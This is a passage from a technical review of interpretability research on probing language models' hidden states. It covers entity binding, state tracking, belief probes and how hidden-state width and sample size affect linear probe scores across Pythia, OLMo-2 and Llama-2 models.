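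Feng and Steinhardt repeated the test with three pairs per passage on Pythia and LLaMA models of different sizes, up to LLaMA-30B. They reported that the interventions worked better in larger models and that only the larger ones had these tags. They charted the results for each size but gave no table of values. A small model that can't answer the question can't give the swapped answer either, so a weak effect in small models may reflect poor performance on the task as much as a different kind of representation.

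The same tags seem to serve several tasks. With three pairs, where chance is 33%, restoring the tags gave 88% accuracy with vectors estimated on the capitals task itself, 80% with vectors from a task about fruits, and 71% with vectors from a task about coloured shapes. The tags don't fully explain binding, though, since Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used another mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) covers nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and ten binding tasks. It concludes that retrieval by position works well for entities near the start or end of a passage but becomes unreliable in the middle, where models also rely on other signals.

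### Binding probes across the Pythia models

The most direct size comparison for binding is in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026). Each passage lists K entities, each paired with a one-word task, followed by a block of distractor tokens and a prompt for one entity's task. The entities and tasks change at random from passage to passage. With K = 6 and a pool of 25 possible tasks, random guessing would be right 4% of the time. A probe that could detect which six tasks were in the passage, but not which entity each belonged to, would be right one time in six, or 16.7%. Ravulapalli and Chadha use this higher figure, 1/K, as their baseline.

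The researchers trained a linear classifier on the middle-layer hidden state of the prompt's last token, using snapshots taken throughout each model's training. For Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, accuracy stayed near the baseline throughout. For Pythia-1B, 1.4B and 6.9B, it rose during training and ended between 0.65 and 0.71, about four times the baseline. They excluded Pythia-2.8B because some of its snapshots had duplicate weights, and they did not test Pythia-12B.

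Accuracy therefore jumps between 410 million and 1 billion parameters, then barely changes over a nearly sevenfold increase in size. The jump coincides with a doubling in width, from 1,024 to 2,048, which gives the probe twice as many inputs. Extra inputs alone probably don't explain the jump, since the width doubles again between 1.4B and 6.9B with almost no gain in accuracy. Extra depth can't explain it either, because Pythia-1B has eight fewer layers than Pythia-410M.

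The plateau may partly be an artefact of probing only the middle layer. In another implementation on Pythia-1.4B, with its own analysis code, Ravulapalli and Chadha chose the layer using a separate set of passages. The probe reached 0.972 at the end of training, so hidden states at that size can hold nearly all the pairings, and a larger model has almost no room to improve on this task. The choice of layer may not explain the whole difference, because the passages also seem to have been easier. The model answered correctly 61% of the time, compared with 32% on the passages used for the steering tests described below.

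The choice of layer is less likely to explain the near-chance result for Pythia-410M, because accuracy stayed between 0.058 and 0.150, below the baseline, even when the layer was chosen on validation passages. The evidence for some kind of threshold is therefore stronger than the evidence for the height of the plateau. It is unclear how sharp the threshold is, because the comparison includes no Pythia model between 410M and 1B. Smaller models might also pass it if they had fewer pairs to distinguish.

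The results for OLMo-2, a more recent open model family, are weaker and don't show a clear size trend. The 1B model ended at 2.33 times the baseline and the 13B model at 1.58 times. The 7B model reached 1.20 times, but its snapshots covered only the first 34 billion tokens of training. Ravulapalli and Chadha treat the OLMo-2 numbers as descriptive. They published summary results for this sweep without the code that generated the probes, so other researchers can't check how the layers were chosen.

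### Steering with the binding probe

A probe can decode the right task even when the model gives the wrong one. To test whether the probe's information could correct such answers, Ravulapalli and Chadha added a vector to the hidden state whenever the probe and the model disagreed. The vector pointed from the model's answer towards the probe's and was half as long as the hidden state. The remaining layers then ran as usual.

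| Model | Training step | Wrong answers | Corrected using the probe's answer | Corrected using the true answer | Corrected by a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 56 | 239 | 12 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 174 | 241 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 18 | 29 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 35 | 98 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 100 | 159 | 15 |

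By the end of training, steering corrected 64% of the errors in Pythia-1.4B and 55% in Pythia-6.9B, so the larger model didn't benefit more. Accuracy over all passages, which also counts the correct answers that steering made wrong, rose from 0.323 to 0.753 in the 1.4B model and from 0.321 to 0.597 in the 6.9B model. At step 8,000, steering slightly lowered accuracy in both models.

These results show that the direction found by the probe can influence the output, but not that the unmodified model uses it. The gap between the probe and the answers also doesn't prove that the model loses the right pairing before the output. The model assigns a score to each possible task, and the right task could be recoverable from the full set of scores even when another scores highest. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this on the errors of the fully trained Pythia-1.4B. A decoder trained on the final hidden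 state had no detectable advantage over one trained on the scores alone.

### When the state changes

In the Pythia experiment, the passage states every pairing, and none of them changes later. Ravulapalli and Chadha also tried a task in which objects move between boxes. There the probe mostly recovered what was stated at the start of the passage. Its accuracy was 0.54 to 0.87 for initial contents but only 0.00 to 0.29 for a box's current contents.

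Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied this kind of task in detail. Their passages put objects in seven boxes and then apply up to 12 operations that add, remove or move objects. Each passage ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the", and the probes read the hidden state of the final "the". Three sets of probes, with one probe in each set for each of 100 possible objects, tested for different information:

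- **Local probes** predict whether the object is in the box named at the end.
- **Global probes** predict which of the seven boxes holds the object, or that none does.
- **Mention probes** predict whether the passage mentioned the object at all.

Tang and colleagues scored the probes only on objects mentioned in the passage, because almost any probe can correctly label the rest as absent. In CodeLlama-13B, a model trained further on computer code, the local probes scored nearly 0.9 (chance was about 0.5), while the global probes stayed below 0.3 (chance was about 0.12). The mention probes did well, so the final token encodes which objects appeared, but not how they are distributed among the boxes.

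Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern, although it is much better at the task. Given two worked examples, it named the exact contents of the queried box 91.3% of the time after one operation on that box, compared with 16.1% for CodeLlama-13B. The global probes still failed on the 70B model's final token. This failure doesn't show that the model loses track of the other boxes, because the earlier tokens remain available through attention. The model can collect the relevant information once the passage names a box, so it doesn't need to hold all seven boxes in one vector. For a place, by contrast, the last token of the name is a natural position to probe, because no later question determines which information is needed.

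Tang and colleagues also tested whether the model updates each box's contents as the operations occur. They trained probes on the box number in each operation, by which point the network has processed that operation and everything before it. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes had an accuracy of 88%, but only 13% of the objects they placed in a box were really there (precision), and they found 29% of the objects that were there (recall).

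A probe can have high accuracy and low precision because most of the mentioned objects are outside any given box, so most object-box pairings are false. Suppose a test contains 1,000 pairings, of which 50 are true. A probe labels 100 as true, and 15 of these are correct. It makes 85 false alarms and misses 35 true pairings, 120 errors in all, so its accuracy is 88%, but its precision is 15% and its recall 30%. Labelling every pairing false would give an accuracy of 95% without finding any true pairings. Tang and colleagues also gave the rarer class more weight in training, which encourages false alarms, so the low precision is partly a result of how they trained the probes.

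| Model and token | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in each operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, box number in each operation | 85% | 51% | 15% |
| CodeLlama-13B, final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The 70B model's probes found more of the true contents than the 13B model's and raised false alarms at nearly the same rate, yet the 13B model would have ranked higher on accuracy alone. In CodeLlama-13B, precision was more than four times higher at the final token than at the operations, although accuracy rose by only one point. Tang and colleagues concluded that models work out a box's contents at the end instead of keeping a running record. Their evidence from the operations is incomplete because they trained those probes only on the last layer, and an earlier layer might hold more information.

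Llama-3.1-70B handles some changes more reliably than CodeLlama-13B. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B marks a removed object as gone from everywhere, whichever box it was removed from. They wrote passages for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. When an object was removed from one box and later put in another, CodeLlama-13B left it out of its answer 62% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B only 1% of the time. When a passage described removing an object from a box that had never contained it, both models often treated the object as gone from its real box, CodeLlama-13B in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. The two models come from different generations and were trained differently, so size may not be the only reason for the improvement.

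### Beliefs as states

A story can also determine what a character believes, and the belief may be false. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one in which a barista fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, which the barista either sees or doesn't. A probe then has to predict whether a statement about the milk is true from the point of view of the barista or of an all-knowing observer. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, probes on many attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) were accurate for the observer's view. For the barista's view, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

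In *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) tested how size affects such probes, using Pythia and Llama-2 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained only to predict the next token with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions or trained further on human feedback. Probes for other people's beliefs became more accurate as models grew, but fine-tuning mattered more. The scores also depended on how the prompt was worded. They also examined whether probes on wide hidden states might memorise their training data. The later version of the paper, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, uses control tasks to rule out such confounds.

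Ravulapalli and Chadha found that fine-tuning OLMo-2-7B on example responses also improved binding. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the pretrained model to 0.953 in the fine-tuned one, and wrong answers fell from 194 to 58 out of 400. This gain in probe accuracy is larger than the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of the three larger Pythia models, although the probes and test passages differ.

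How well models answer questions about beliefs similarly depends on both size and training. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested Pythia and OLMo-2 on stories in which a character holds a false belief. Only models that were large enough and had trained for long enough did better than chance, and the ability appeared relatively late in pretraining. Training after pretraining helped most when the character's belief was false and the story only implied that belief. Models generally learned to answer questions about the actual situation earlier than questions about beliefs, and answered them more accurately.

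### A step for bindings, a slope for places

Both kinds of fact have been probed in the Pythia models, but only the shapes of the two trends can be compared, because Godey and colleagues scored places by R² at each model's best layer, while Ravulapalli and Chadha scored bindings by accuracy at the middle layer. Scores for places rise gradually from the smallest model upwards. Binding is close to undetectable at 160M and 410M, and accuracy rises abruptly in larger models. The contrast is clearest at 160M, where probes of the 768-entry hidden state explain more than half the variance in where places are but can barely tell which task belongs to which entity.

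One likely reason is that a model can learn geography piece by piece. Each additional town or province it can place raises R² a little, and R² gives partial credit for a rough answer such as the right continent. Binding seems to need a mechanism for keeping several pairs apart, and a model without one gets no partial credit. Once a model has the mechanism, simple lists of pairs soon become too easy to show further gains from size.

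In the harder test, where the boxes' contents change, accuracy might keep rising with model size over a wider range. The evidence so far comes mainly from a 13B model and a 70B model of different generations, not from one family measured at several sizes. It suggests that larger models answer more accurately and lose track of fewer objects, but that the hidden state at the final token still encodes only the contents of the queried box.

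## How the width of the hidden state affects a probe, in theory

A probe's size depends on the width of the hidden state, so a probe for latitude and longitude has 1,536 coefficients on Pythia-160M and 16,384 on Llama-2-70B. Suppose two models had learned the same geography and differed only in width. If the probe on the wider model scored higher on held-out places, part of the rise in scores with model size would come from the probe.

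In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) studied autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short vector and rebuild the image from it. They trained autoencoders with vectors of 5 to 500 entries on images that vary in seven known ways, then trained probes of increasing flexibility to recover those seven factors from the vectors. With 10 entries, the flexible probes already scored 0.99 out of 1, so longer vectors could add almost no information about the factors. But the information was easier to extract from longer vectors. A measure of ease of extraction, which is highest when the simplest probe does as well as the best one, rose from 0.72 at 10 entries to 0.93 at 500. Eastwood and colleagues find it unsurprising that the simplest probes score better on longer vectors, since those probes have more parameters.

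### Readout error and estimation error

A probe's error on held-out items has two parts. The readout error is what the best possible linear formula would still get wrong. The estimation error is the additional error from fitting the formula to a limited number of labelled examples. Adding entries to a hidden state can't increase the readout error, because the formula can give the new entries a weight of zero. It usually increases the estimation error, because the probe must estimate more weights from the same examples.

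*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) measured both parts for 169 vision models. Linear probes used each model's internal vectors to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images. The readout error was estimated mainly from the probe's mistakes on its training photographs, and the estimation error from the additional mistakes it made on photographs it was not trained on. Models with longer vectors had a lower readout error and a higher estimation error, and this pattern held among models that differed only in vector length. Models with more parameters had a lower readout error and about the same estimation error.

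In these vision models, size and vector length had different effects, which is some reason to think that a larger model helps a probe in ways beyond giving it more inputs. The evidence is correlational, though. Dubois and colleagues trained only 14 of the models themselves and warn that the selection of models may be biased.

Whether a longer vector helps depends on the number of labelled examples. For one model, shortening the vector from 1,536 entries to 384 barely changed accuracy when the probe was trained on all the photographs (77.3% to 77.0%). When the probe was trained on three photographs per category, the same change raised accuracy from 49.6% to 57.9%.

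### Irrelevant entries and 31,700 places

Gurnee and Tegmark's world list leaves about 31,700 places for training after a fifth of the names are set aside. That is nearly eight places per probe coefficient at Llama-2-7B's width of 4,096, and nearly four at Llama-2-70B's width of 8,192.

Suppose every entry of the hidden state were random noise unrelated to geography. With *n* training places and *d* entries, the targets can vary in *n* independent directions, and the regression can match them in *d* of those, so it would explain about *d*/*n* of the variance in its training data.

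On new places, the same coefficients predict worse than always guessing the average. If the entries are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the regression has no penalty, the squared coefficients sum on average to *d*/(*n* − *d* − 1) times the variance of the target. The predictions for new places are then noise with that variance, which adds to the squared error of always guessing the average. Held-out R² is therefore about −*d*/(*n* − *d* − 1).

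| Width | Training R² from noise | Held-out R² from noise | Factor by which estimation multiplies the readout error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 1.02 |
| 4,096 | 0.13 | −0.15 | 1.15 |
| 8,192 | 0.26 | −0.35 | 1.35 |

Even if the hidden states contained no geographic information, the wider model would have twice the R² of the narrower one on the training data, but it would do worse on held-out places.

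The last column covers hidden states that do contain geographic information. Under the same assumptions, the unexplained variance on held-out places is the readout error, which is the share of variance the best linear formula leaves unexplained, multiplied by (*n* − 1)/(*n* − *d* − 1). If the best formula leaves 10% unexplained at width 4,096, the fitted probe would leave 11.5%. At width 8,192, the fitted probe would match that only if the best formula left 8.5%. Without a penalty, the 70B model's greater width therefore puts it at a disadvantage, which makes its higher score on world places harder to dismiss as an effect of width.

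Ridge regression reduces this handicap. Given pure noise, cross-validation would choose a penalty so large that the probe predicted roughly the average for every place, and R² would be close to zero. Extra coefficients alone therefore can't produce a good held-out score, with or without a penalty. If a wider model scores higher on tens of thousands of places, its hidden state must contain information useful for locating them.

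### Extra entries that do help

Adding an entry to the hidden state can help a linear probe even if the entry contains no new information. Suppose the state has a single entry *s*, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the target is *s*². A linear probe scores an R² of zero, because the target is the same at −*s* as at *s*. Adding a second entry equal to *s*² raises R² to 1, even though the second entry can be computed from the first.

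Extra noisy copies of a fact also help a probe. Suppose each entry holds the latitude plus independent noise with 400 times the latitude's variance. A single entry is of little use, but averaging many of them cancels most of the noise. The best formula leaves 400/(4,096 + 400), or 8.9%, of the variance unexplained with 4,096 entries and 4.7% with 8,192. Exact copies of existing entries add nothing, which fits Godey and colleagues' finding that duplicating the features slightly lowered their scores.

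Whether the wider model "knows more" in these cases depends on what counts as knowing. In the *s*² example, both versions of the hidden state contain the same information, but a linear formula can use it in only one of them. The linear form matters to the model as well as to the probe, because each attention and feed-forward step begins by applying linear maps to the hidden state.

### Fewer examples than entries

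A probe for entity states may have only a few hundred training passages, fewer than the number of entries in most hidden states. When the number of passages *n* is smaller than the width, the *n* hidden states are almost always linearly independent, so a linear probe can fit any *n* labels exactly, even random ones. The training score therefore doesn't show whether the hidden states encode entity states.

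Thomas Cover showed in 1965 how this changes as examples are added. Take *n* points in *d* dimensions with no special alignments, and consider every way of labelling them yes or no. The share of labellings that a linear classifier (without an intercept) can fit perfectly is

2^(1−n) · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The share is 1 as long as *n* is at most *d*, and exactly one half when *n* is 2*d*. With 400 passages, a probe can fit any yes-or-no labelling even on Pythia-160M, whose width is 768. With 2,000 passages, it can fit any labelling at width 2,048, about 86% of labellings at width 1,024, and practically none at width 768.

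Held-out scores remain informative when there are fewer training examples than hidden-state entries, but width affects them differently. Many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly, and an unpenalised regression normally gives the one with the smallest coefficients. If the entries are irrelevant, its held-out R² is about −*n*/(*d* − *n* − 1), where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the width. With 400 examples, that is −1.09 at width 768, −0.24 at width 2,048 and −0.11 at width 4,096. Extra width therefore improves the held-out score without adding any information, but only by bringing it closer to zero.

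A probe fitted without a penalty does worst when the width is close to the number of training examples. With about 1,000 passages, Pythia-410M (width 1,024) would be near that point and Pythia-1B (width 2,048) well past it, so the regression alone could produce a jump between the two models. This doesn't show that the jump Ravulapalli and Chadha found in binding is an artefact, but it is a reason to tune the penalty separately for each model.

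There is no agreed minimum number of training examples for a probe. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* recommends many more examples than dimensions, perhaps tens of thousands for the most advanced models. For smaller datasets, it suggests first compressing the hidden states with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which they vary most.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, tried to use a statistical guarantee to work out how many training examples a classifier probe needs. In their worked example, 40,000 examples bring a probe on 4,096-entry vectors within five percentage points of the best possible accuracy. The calculation appears to miscount the possible classifiers as 2³² × 4,097. With 4,097 weights and 2³² possible values for each, there are (2³²)^4,097. With that count, the same formula gives about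 73 million examples, so the guarantee has no practical use at this width. The sample sizes they recommended were still large enough in their own experiments to detect the differences between probes at least 80% of the time.

### Why places and dates might be spread over many dimensions

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a theory of why a linear probe can find dates and places at all, and why more dimensions would help it. They start from static word vectors, which depend only on how often words occur near each other. Training these vectors amounts to approximating a table *M* with a row and a column for every word:

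M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i·P_j)]

Here P_ij is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur together, and P_i is how common word *i* is. An entry of *M* is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance. The components of the word vectors are the eigenvectors of *M*, in order of importance. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, and multiplying it by *M* changes only its scale.

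Now consider words for points in time. Karkada and colleagues assume that M_ij depends only on the distance between the two dates, so that M_ij = C(|x_i − x_j|), where x_i is the date of word *i*. The dates are evenly spaced and, in the simplest case, wrap around like the months of the year. Take a wave over the dates, cos(k·x), and multiply it by *M*. The result for word *j* is a sum over all time gaps *a*:

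Σ C(|a|)·cos(k(x_j + a)) = cos(k·x_j)·Σ C(|a|)·cos(k·a) − sin(k·x_j)·Σ C(|a|)·sin(k·a)

The last sum is zero because the terms for equal gaps forwards and backwards, such as five years each way, cancel. This leaves the original wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. The same holds for sine waves.

The constant determines how strongly each wave appears in the word vectors. In Wikipedia, the tendency of years to occur together falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between them. If C = exp(−distance/σ) describes this decline, the constant is about 2σ/(1 + σ²k²), which shrinks as the frequency *k* rises. The leading components are therefore slow waves, which separate early dates from late ones, and later components are faster waves that add finer detail. For dates that don't wrap around, such as historical years, the waves have slightly different frequencies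 but the same order.

A linear probe can rebuild the date by adding waves together. On a scale from −1 to 1,

x = (2/π)·[sin(πx) − sin(2πx)/2 + sin(3πx)/3 − …]

The first sine wave leaves 39% of the variance in *x* unexplained, the first two leave 24%, the first three leave 17% and the first ten leave 6%. Each added wave makes the decoded date more precise, but by less than the one before.

Karkada and colleagues' Proposition 4 turns this into a bound for a probe that uses the *r* leading components. If slower waves always come first, and the number of words is very large, some linear probe has an unexplained share of at most

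ε²(r) ≤ (6/π²) / [(r/Vol_D)^(1/D) − √D/2]

*D* is the number of coordinates, 1 for time and 2 for places. Vol_D is the size of a ball of radius 1 in *D* dimensions, which is 2 for time and π for places. For large *r*, the bound shrinks in proportion to r^(−1/D). Doubling the number of components *r* therefore halves the bound for dates but reduces it by about 29% for places, because a map needs waves in two directions.

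They tested the prediction on word vectors trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, using the years 1900 to 2020. They kept the *r* leading components, fitted an unpenalised regression to 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on another 60, repeating this 100 times for each *r*. As *r* grew, the training error fell at about the predicted rate and reached zero at *r* = 60, where the regression had as many coefficients as training years. The test error peaked at the same point, as the formulas for irrelevant entries would suggest. Tuning a ridge penalty removed the peak.

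The fit to real text is good, but the waves have kinks around the two world wars because Wikipedia's many articles about the wars link those years unusually strongly. For the 48 contiguous US states, a model in which co-occurrence depends only on distance produced slow waves across the map. Similar patterns appeared in word vectors and in the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, after Karkada and colleagues set aside a component that mostly marked two-token names.

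When the researchers erased the co-occurrences between months from the table, 1,000-dimensional vectors still arranged the months in a circle, so the waves don't depend on a few direct mentions. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, so the rest of the vocabulary contains information about the calendar too. They argue that the same should apply to geography.

In this theory, extra width can raise a probe's score by making room for faster waves. Doubling the width from Llama-2-7B to 70B would cut the unexplained variance by about half for dates and 29% for places, if the number of useful components also doubled. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores imply reductions for dates of 46% (entertainment), 42% (headlines) and 23% (historical figures), and for places of 32% (US), 25% (world) and 18% (New York City). All but historical figures are loosely in line with the prediction, but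 this is weak support because the theory doesn't determine how many of a model's 4,096 or 8,192 dimensions are devoted to geography, and the 70B model also has ten times the parameters. The theory's proofs also cover only word vectors, while a language model uses context and has to combine the tokens of names such as "Borden Avenue Bridge".

### Superposition and the case for keeping width

Width may also be part of how a model stores knowledge. If so, correcting for it would remove a real difference between models.

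Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than its hidden state has dimensions. A feature is any property the network represents, such as "is in France" or "mentions a dog", and each has its own direction in the hidden state. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, so with more features some directions must overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active, which is called interference.

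*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) gives a lower limit of √[(ν − m)/(m(ν − 1))] on the largest overlap between any two of ν unit vectors in *m* dimensions. When there are many more vectors than dimensions, this limit is close to √(1/m). Squared overlaps, which determine the error from interference, can therefore be around 1/*m*, and they halve when the width doubles. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, each with a squared overlap of 1/*m*, they add noise with a variance of about 0.024 at width 4,096 and 0.012 at width 8,192.

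To see how overlap between features affects a network's performance, one study trained a small model to compress a long list of features into *m* numbers, where *m* is the model's width, and then recover the list. It controlled the overlap by changing a training setting called weight decay. With little overlap, the model kept the most common features and dropped the rest, and the benefit of width depended on how common the dropped features were. When the model kept all its features in overlapping directions, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m* for a wide range of feature frequencies. The study then examined four families of open language models, found strong overlap in all of them, and reported that their prediction errors matched the small model.

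If Liu and colleagues are right, a wider model predicts text better partly because its features interfere less, and a probe benefits for the same reason. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that language models' errors fall with width with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's exponent of 1. They caution that this agreement doesn't identify superposition as the mechanism. A wider model usually has more parameters, and other explanations also predict that errors fall as a power of size.

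The width of a hidden state limits how many features can be active at once more tightly than how many it can store. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of stored features can grow exponentially with width, even if a linear formula has to read them. According to Shi and colleagues, a linear map that reads every combination of active features needs a width nearly proportional to the square of the number of active features. Doubling the width would therefore let a linear map handle only about 1.4 times as many. Methods that search for the few active features can manage with a width roughly proportional to the number of active features, apart from a logarithmic factor.

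A linear probe may therefore miss information in a narrow hidden state that a better method could find. Shi and colleagues give an extreme example in which two rarely active features share one dimension. Any linear probe leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a simple nonlinear probe recovers both features almost perfectly when they are rare enough. Gurnee and Tegmark's results suggest that linear probes miss little information about places and dates in Llama-2, since their nonlinear probe hardly improved on the linear one. But their nonlinear probe was a small network, and it could still have missed information that a dedicated search for active features would recover.

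These arguments complicate the obvious control, a matched-dimension probe, which gets the same number of input features from every model. Projecting each hidden state onto 768 random directions achieves this, but it squeezes a wide model's features into a smaller space and brings back the interference that its width had reduced. PCA instead keeps the 768 directions with the most variance, which may leave out fine geographic detail. If a larger model still scores higher on a matched-dimension probe, the number of probe inputs can't be the reason. If its advantage disappears, the original gain may have come from the extra coefficients or from the cleaner storage that a wider hidden state allows, and the matched probe alone can't be used to separate these two explanations.

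## Experiments that separate hidden-state width from what the model has learned

A wider hidden state can raise a probe's held-out score even if the model has learned nothing more about the world. To separate width from learning, researchers have changed the probe's input, compared models of the same width, and varied the number of labelled examples.

### Joining each hidden state to a copy of itself

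Godey and colleagues duplicated the features of each hidden state and got slightly lower scores. They concluded that the larger models' better scores were not due to dimensionality alone.

The conclusion may be right, but this check can't support it. Let **X** be the table of hidden states and **y** the target, and let **a** and **b** be the coefficients a ridge regression gives to the two copies. The prediction is **Xa** + **Xb**, or **Xc** with **c** = **a** + **b**. With penalty λ, the regression minimises

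‖y − Xc‖² + λ(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)

The two squared lengths in the penalty always add up to ½‖**c**‖² + ½‖**a** − **b**‖². The predictions depend only on **c**, so the regression can make the second part zero at no cost by setting **a** = **b**. It is then minimising

‖y − Xc‖² + (λ/2)‖c‖²

This is ordinary ridge regression on **X** with half the penalty. In the earlier example with inputs 1, 2 and 3 and targets 2, 4 and 6, a penalty of 14 gave a coefficient of 1. If the input is duplicated at the same penalty, each copy gets a coefficient of 2/3, for a total of 4/3. A single input with a penalty of 7 gives the same result, 28/21 = 4/3.

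Duplicating the inputs therefore gives the probe no new directions. If Godey and colleagues had freely retuned the penalty afterward, the scores wouldn't have changed. They don't state their penalty, but if it was already at or below its best value, one would expect a small drop in scores. A useful test has to change the number of independent directions, either by removing some from the wide models or by computing new features from the narrow ones.

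### Probes on a few principal components

Gurnee and Tegmark were concerned that a probe with 4,096 to 8,192 coefficients per target could memorise a good deal, so they reduced each hidden state to its *k* largest principal components. This cut the number of coefficients by two to three orders of magnitude. With 50 components and about 31,700 training places, estimation error adds less than 0.2% to the unexplained variance, according to the formula, so the probe's size hardly matters for any of the models.

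They plotted R² and rank correlation against *k* for each Llama-2 model and dataset but did not tabulate the values. Rank correlation rose much faster than R² as *k* grew, which they took as evidence that the models represent space and time explicitly. In their interpretation, the information is strong enough to appear among the top dozen components, and the probe needs its remaining coefficients to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees or years.

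Some of that gap would appear regardless of what the model represents. For a well-calibrated linear probe, R² on held-out items is the square of the ordinary correlation between prediction and truth, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an R² of 0.25, and 0.7 to 0.49. Rank correlation is usually close to the ordinary correlation, so its curve will be higher than the R² curve and rise earlier. Only a gap larger than squaring produces would support their interpretation.

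Gurnee and Tegmark don't compare the three model sizes when they discuss the curves. Such a comparison would need care because PCA ranks directions by how much the hidden states vary along them, whether or not those directions relate to geography. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the first several components mostly separated types of entity, which is why a probe needs more than a few components.

Suppose two models both store latitude perfectly along one direction, but that direction ranks tenth by variance in the smaller model and sixtieth in the larger one, which also represents many other distinctions. A probe on the top 50 principal components would score close to 1 for the smaller model and close to 0 for the larger one, although probes on the full hidden states would score the same for both. A fixed *k* can therefore make a larger model appear to know less than it does. It can also favor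 a model in which geography accounts for most of the variance. Reporting scores across many values of *k* is safer than using a single value, such as the 300 components in the comparison with static word vectors in the next section.

### More flexible probes

Gurnee and Tegmark's nonlinear probe tests the other direction, because it computes 256 new features from the hidden state before making a prediction. On Llama-2-7B it has about a million weights, 128 times as many as the linear probe for latitude and longitude. If the smaller models encoded places and dates in a form that a linear regression can't use, this probe should help them more than it helps the 70B model.

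On world places, the 70B model's lead over the 7B model was almost the same with the nonlinear probe (0.029 in R²) as with the linear one (0.030). The nonlinear probe raised R² by 0.016 at 7B, 0.020 at 13B and 0.015 at 70B. Averaged over the six datasets, it changed R² by −0.021 at 7B, +0.007 at 13B and −0.005 at 70B. The loss at 7B comes mostly from headlines, where R² dropped from 0.564 to 0.467, probably because the probe's million weights overfit some 23,000 training headlines.

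Researchers disagree about how flexible a probe should be. Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues argue for the most complex probe because it gives the best estimate of the information a model holds, while others warn that a complex probe may infer features the network never uses. The choice between linear and nonlinear probes makes little practical difference for places and dates in Llama-2, but the smallest model in that comparison has a hidden-state width of 4,096. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a nonlinear probe would close the accuracy gap between larger Pythia models and Pythia-160M, whose 768-entry hidden state should be the most crowded.

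### Single neurons

A neuron in the feed-forward step computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. It is therefore a small probe whose weights come from pretraining instead of from labelled places. Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as their fitted probes, and found several that track latitude, longitude or dates across every type of entity in a dataset. They describe the supervised probe as an approximate upper limit on how well a model represents a place, and the single neuron as a lower limit.

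Gurnee and Tegmark also switched off another location neuron in Llama-2-7B. The ten Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most were all about climate, and many named a Köppen climate category. Climate depends on location, so a location neuron would plausibly help predict such text.

Reading out a neuron involves no fitted coefficients, so width can't inflate the score by adding more of them. Searching for the best neuron still can, because larger models have more neurons to search and the best of a larger set tends to score higher. A standard layer of width *d* has 4*d* neurons, which gives Pythia-160M about 37,000 neurons and Pythia-12B about 737,000. If the neurons' correlations with release dates were pure noise, the larger search would be harmless, because with some 31,000 names the best neuron in either model would correlate at less than 0.03, far below the 0.77 of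 the date neuron in Llama-2-7B.

But if real correlations are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both models, the best neuron would reach about 0.42 in the smaller model and 0.48 in the larger, even though the typical neuron is no better. Comparing best neurons across sizes would require equally large random samples of neurons from each model. Gurnee and Tegmark used neurons to argue that models use information about place and time, and didn't compare model sizes this way.

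### Models of equal width

Pythia-6.9B and Llama-2-7B have the same width and depth, so they can be compared without altering their hidden states. World facts can be read much more accurately from Llama-2, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because it was trained on a larger corpus.

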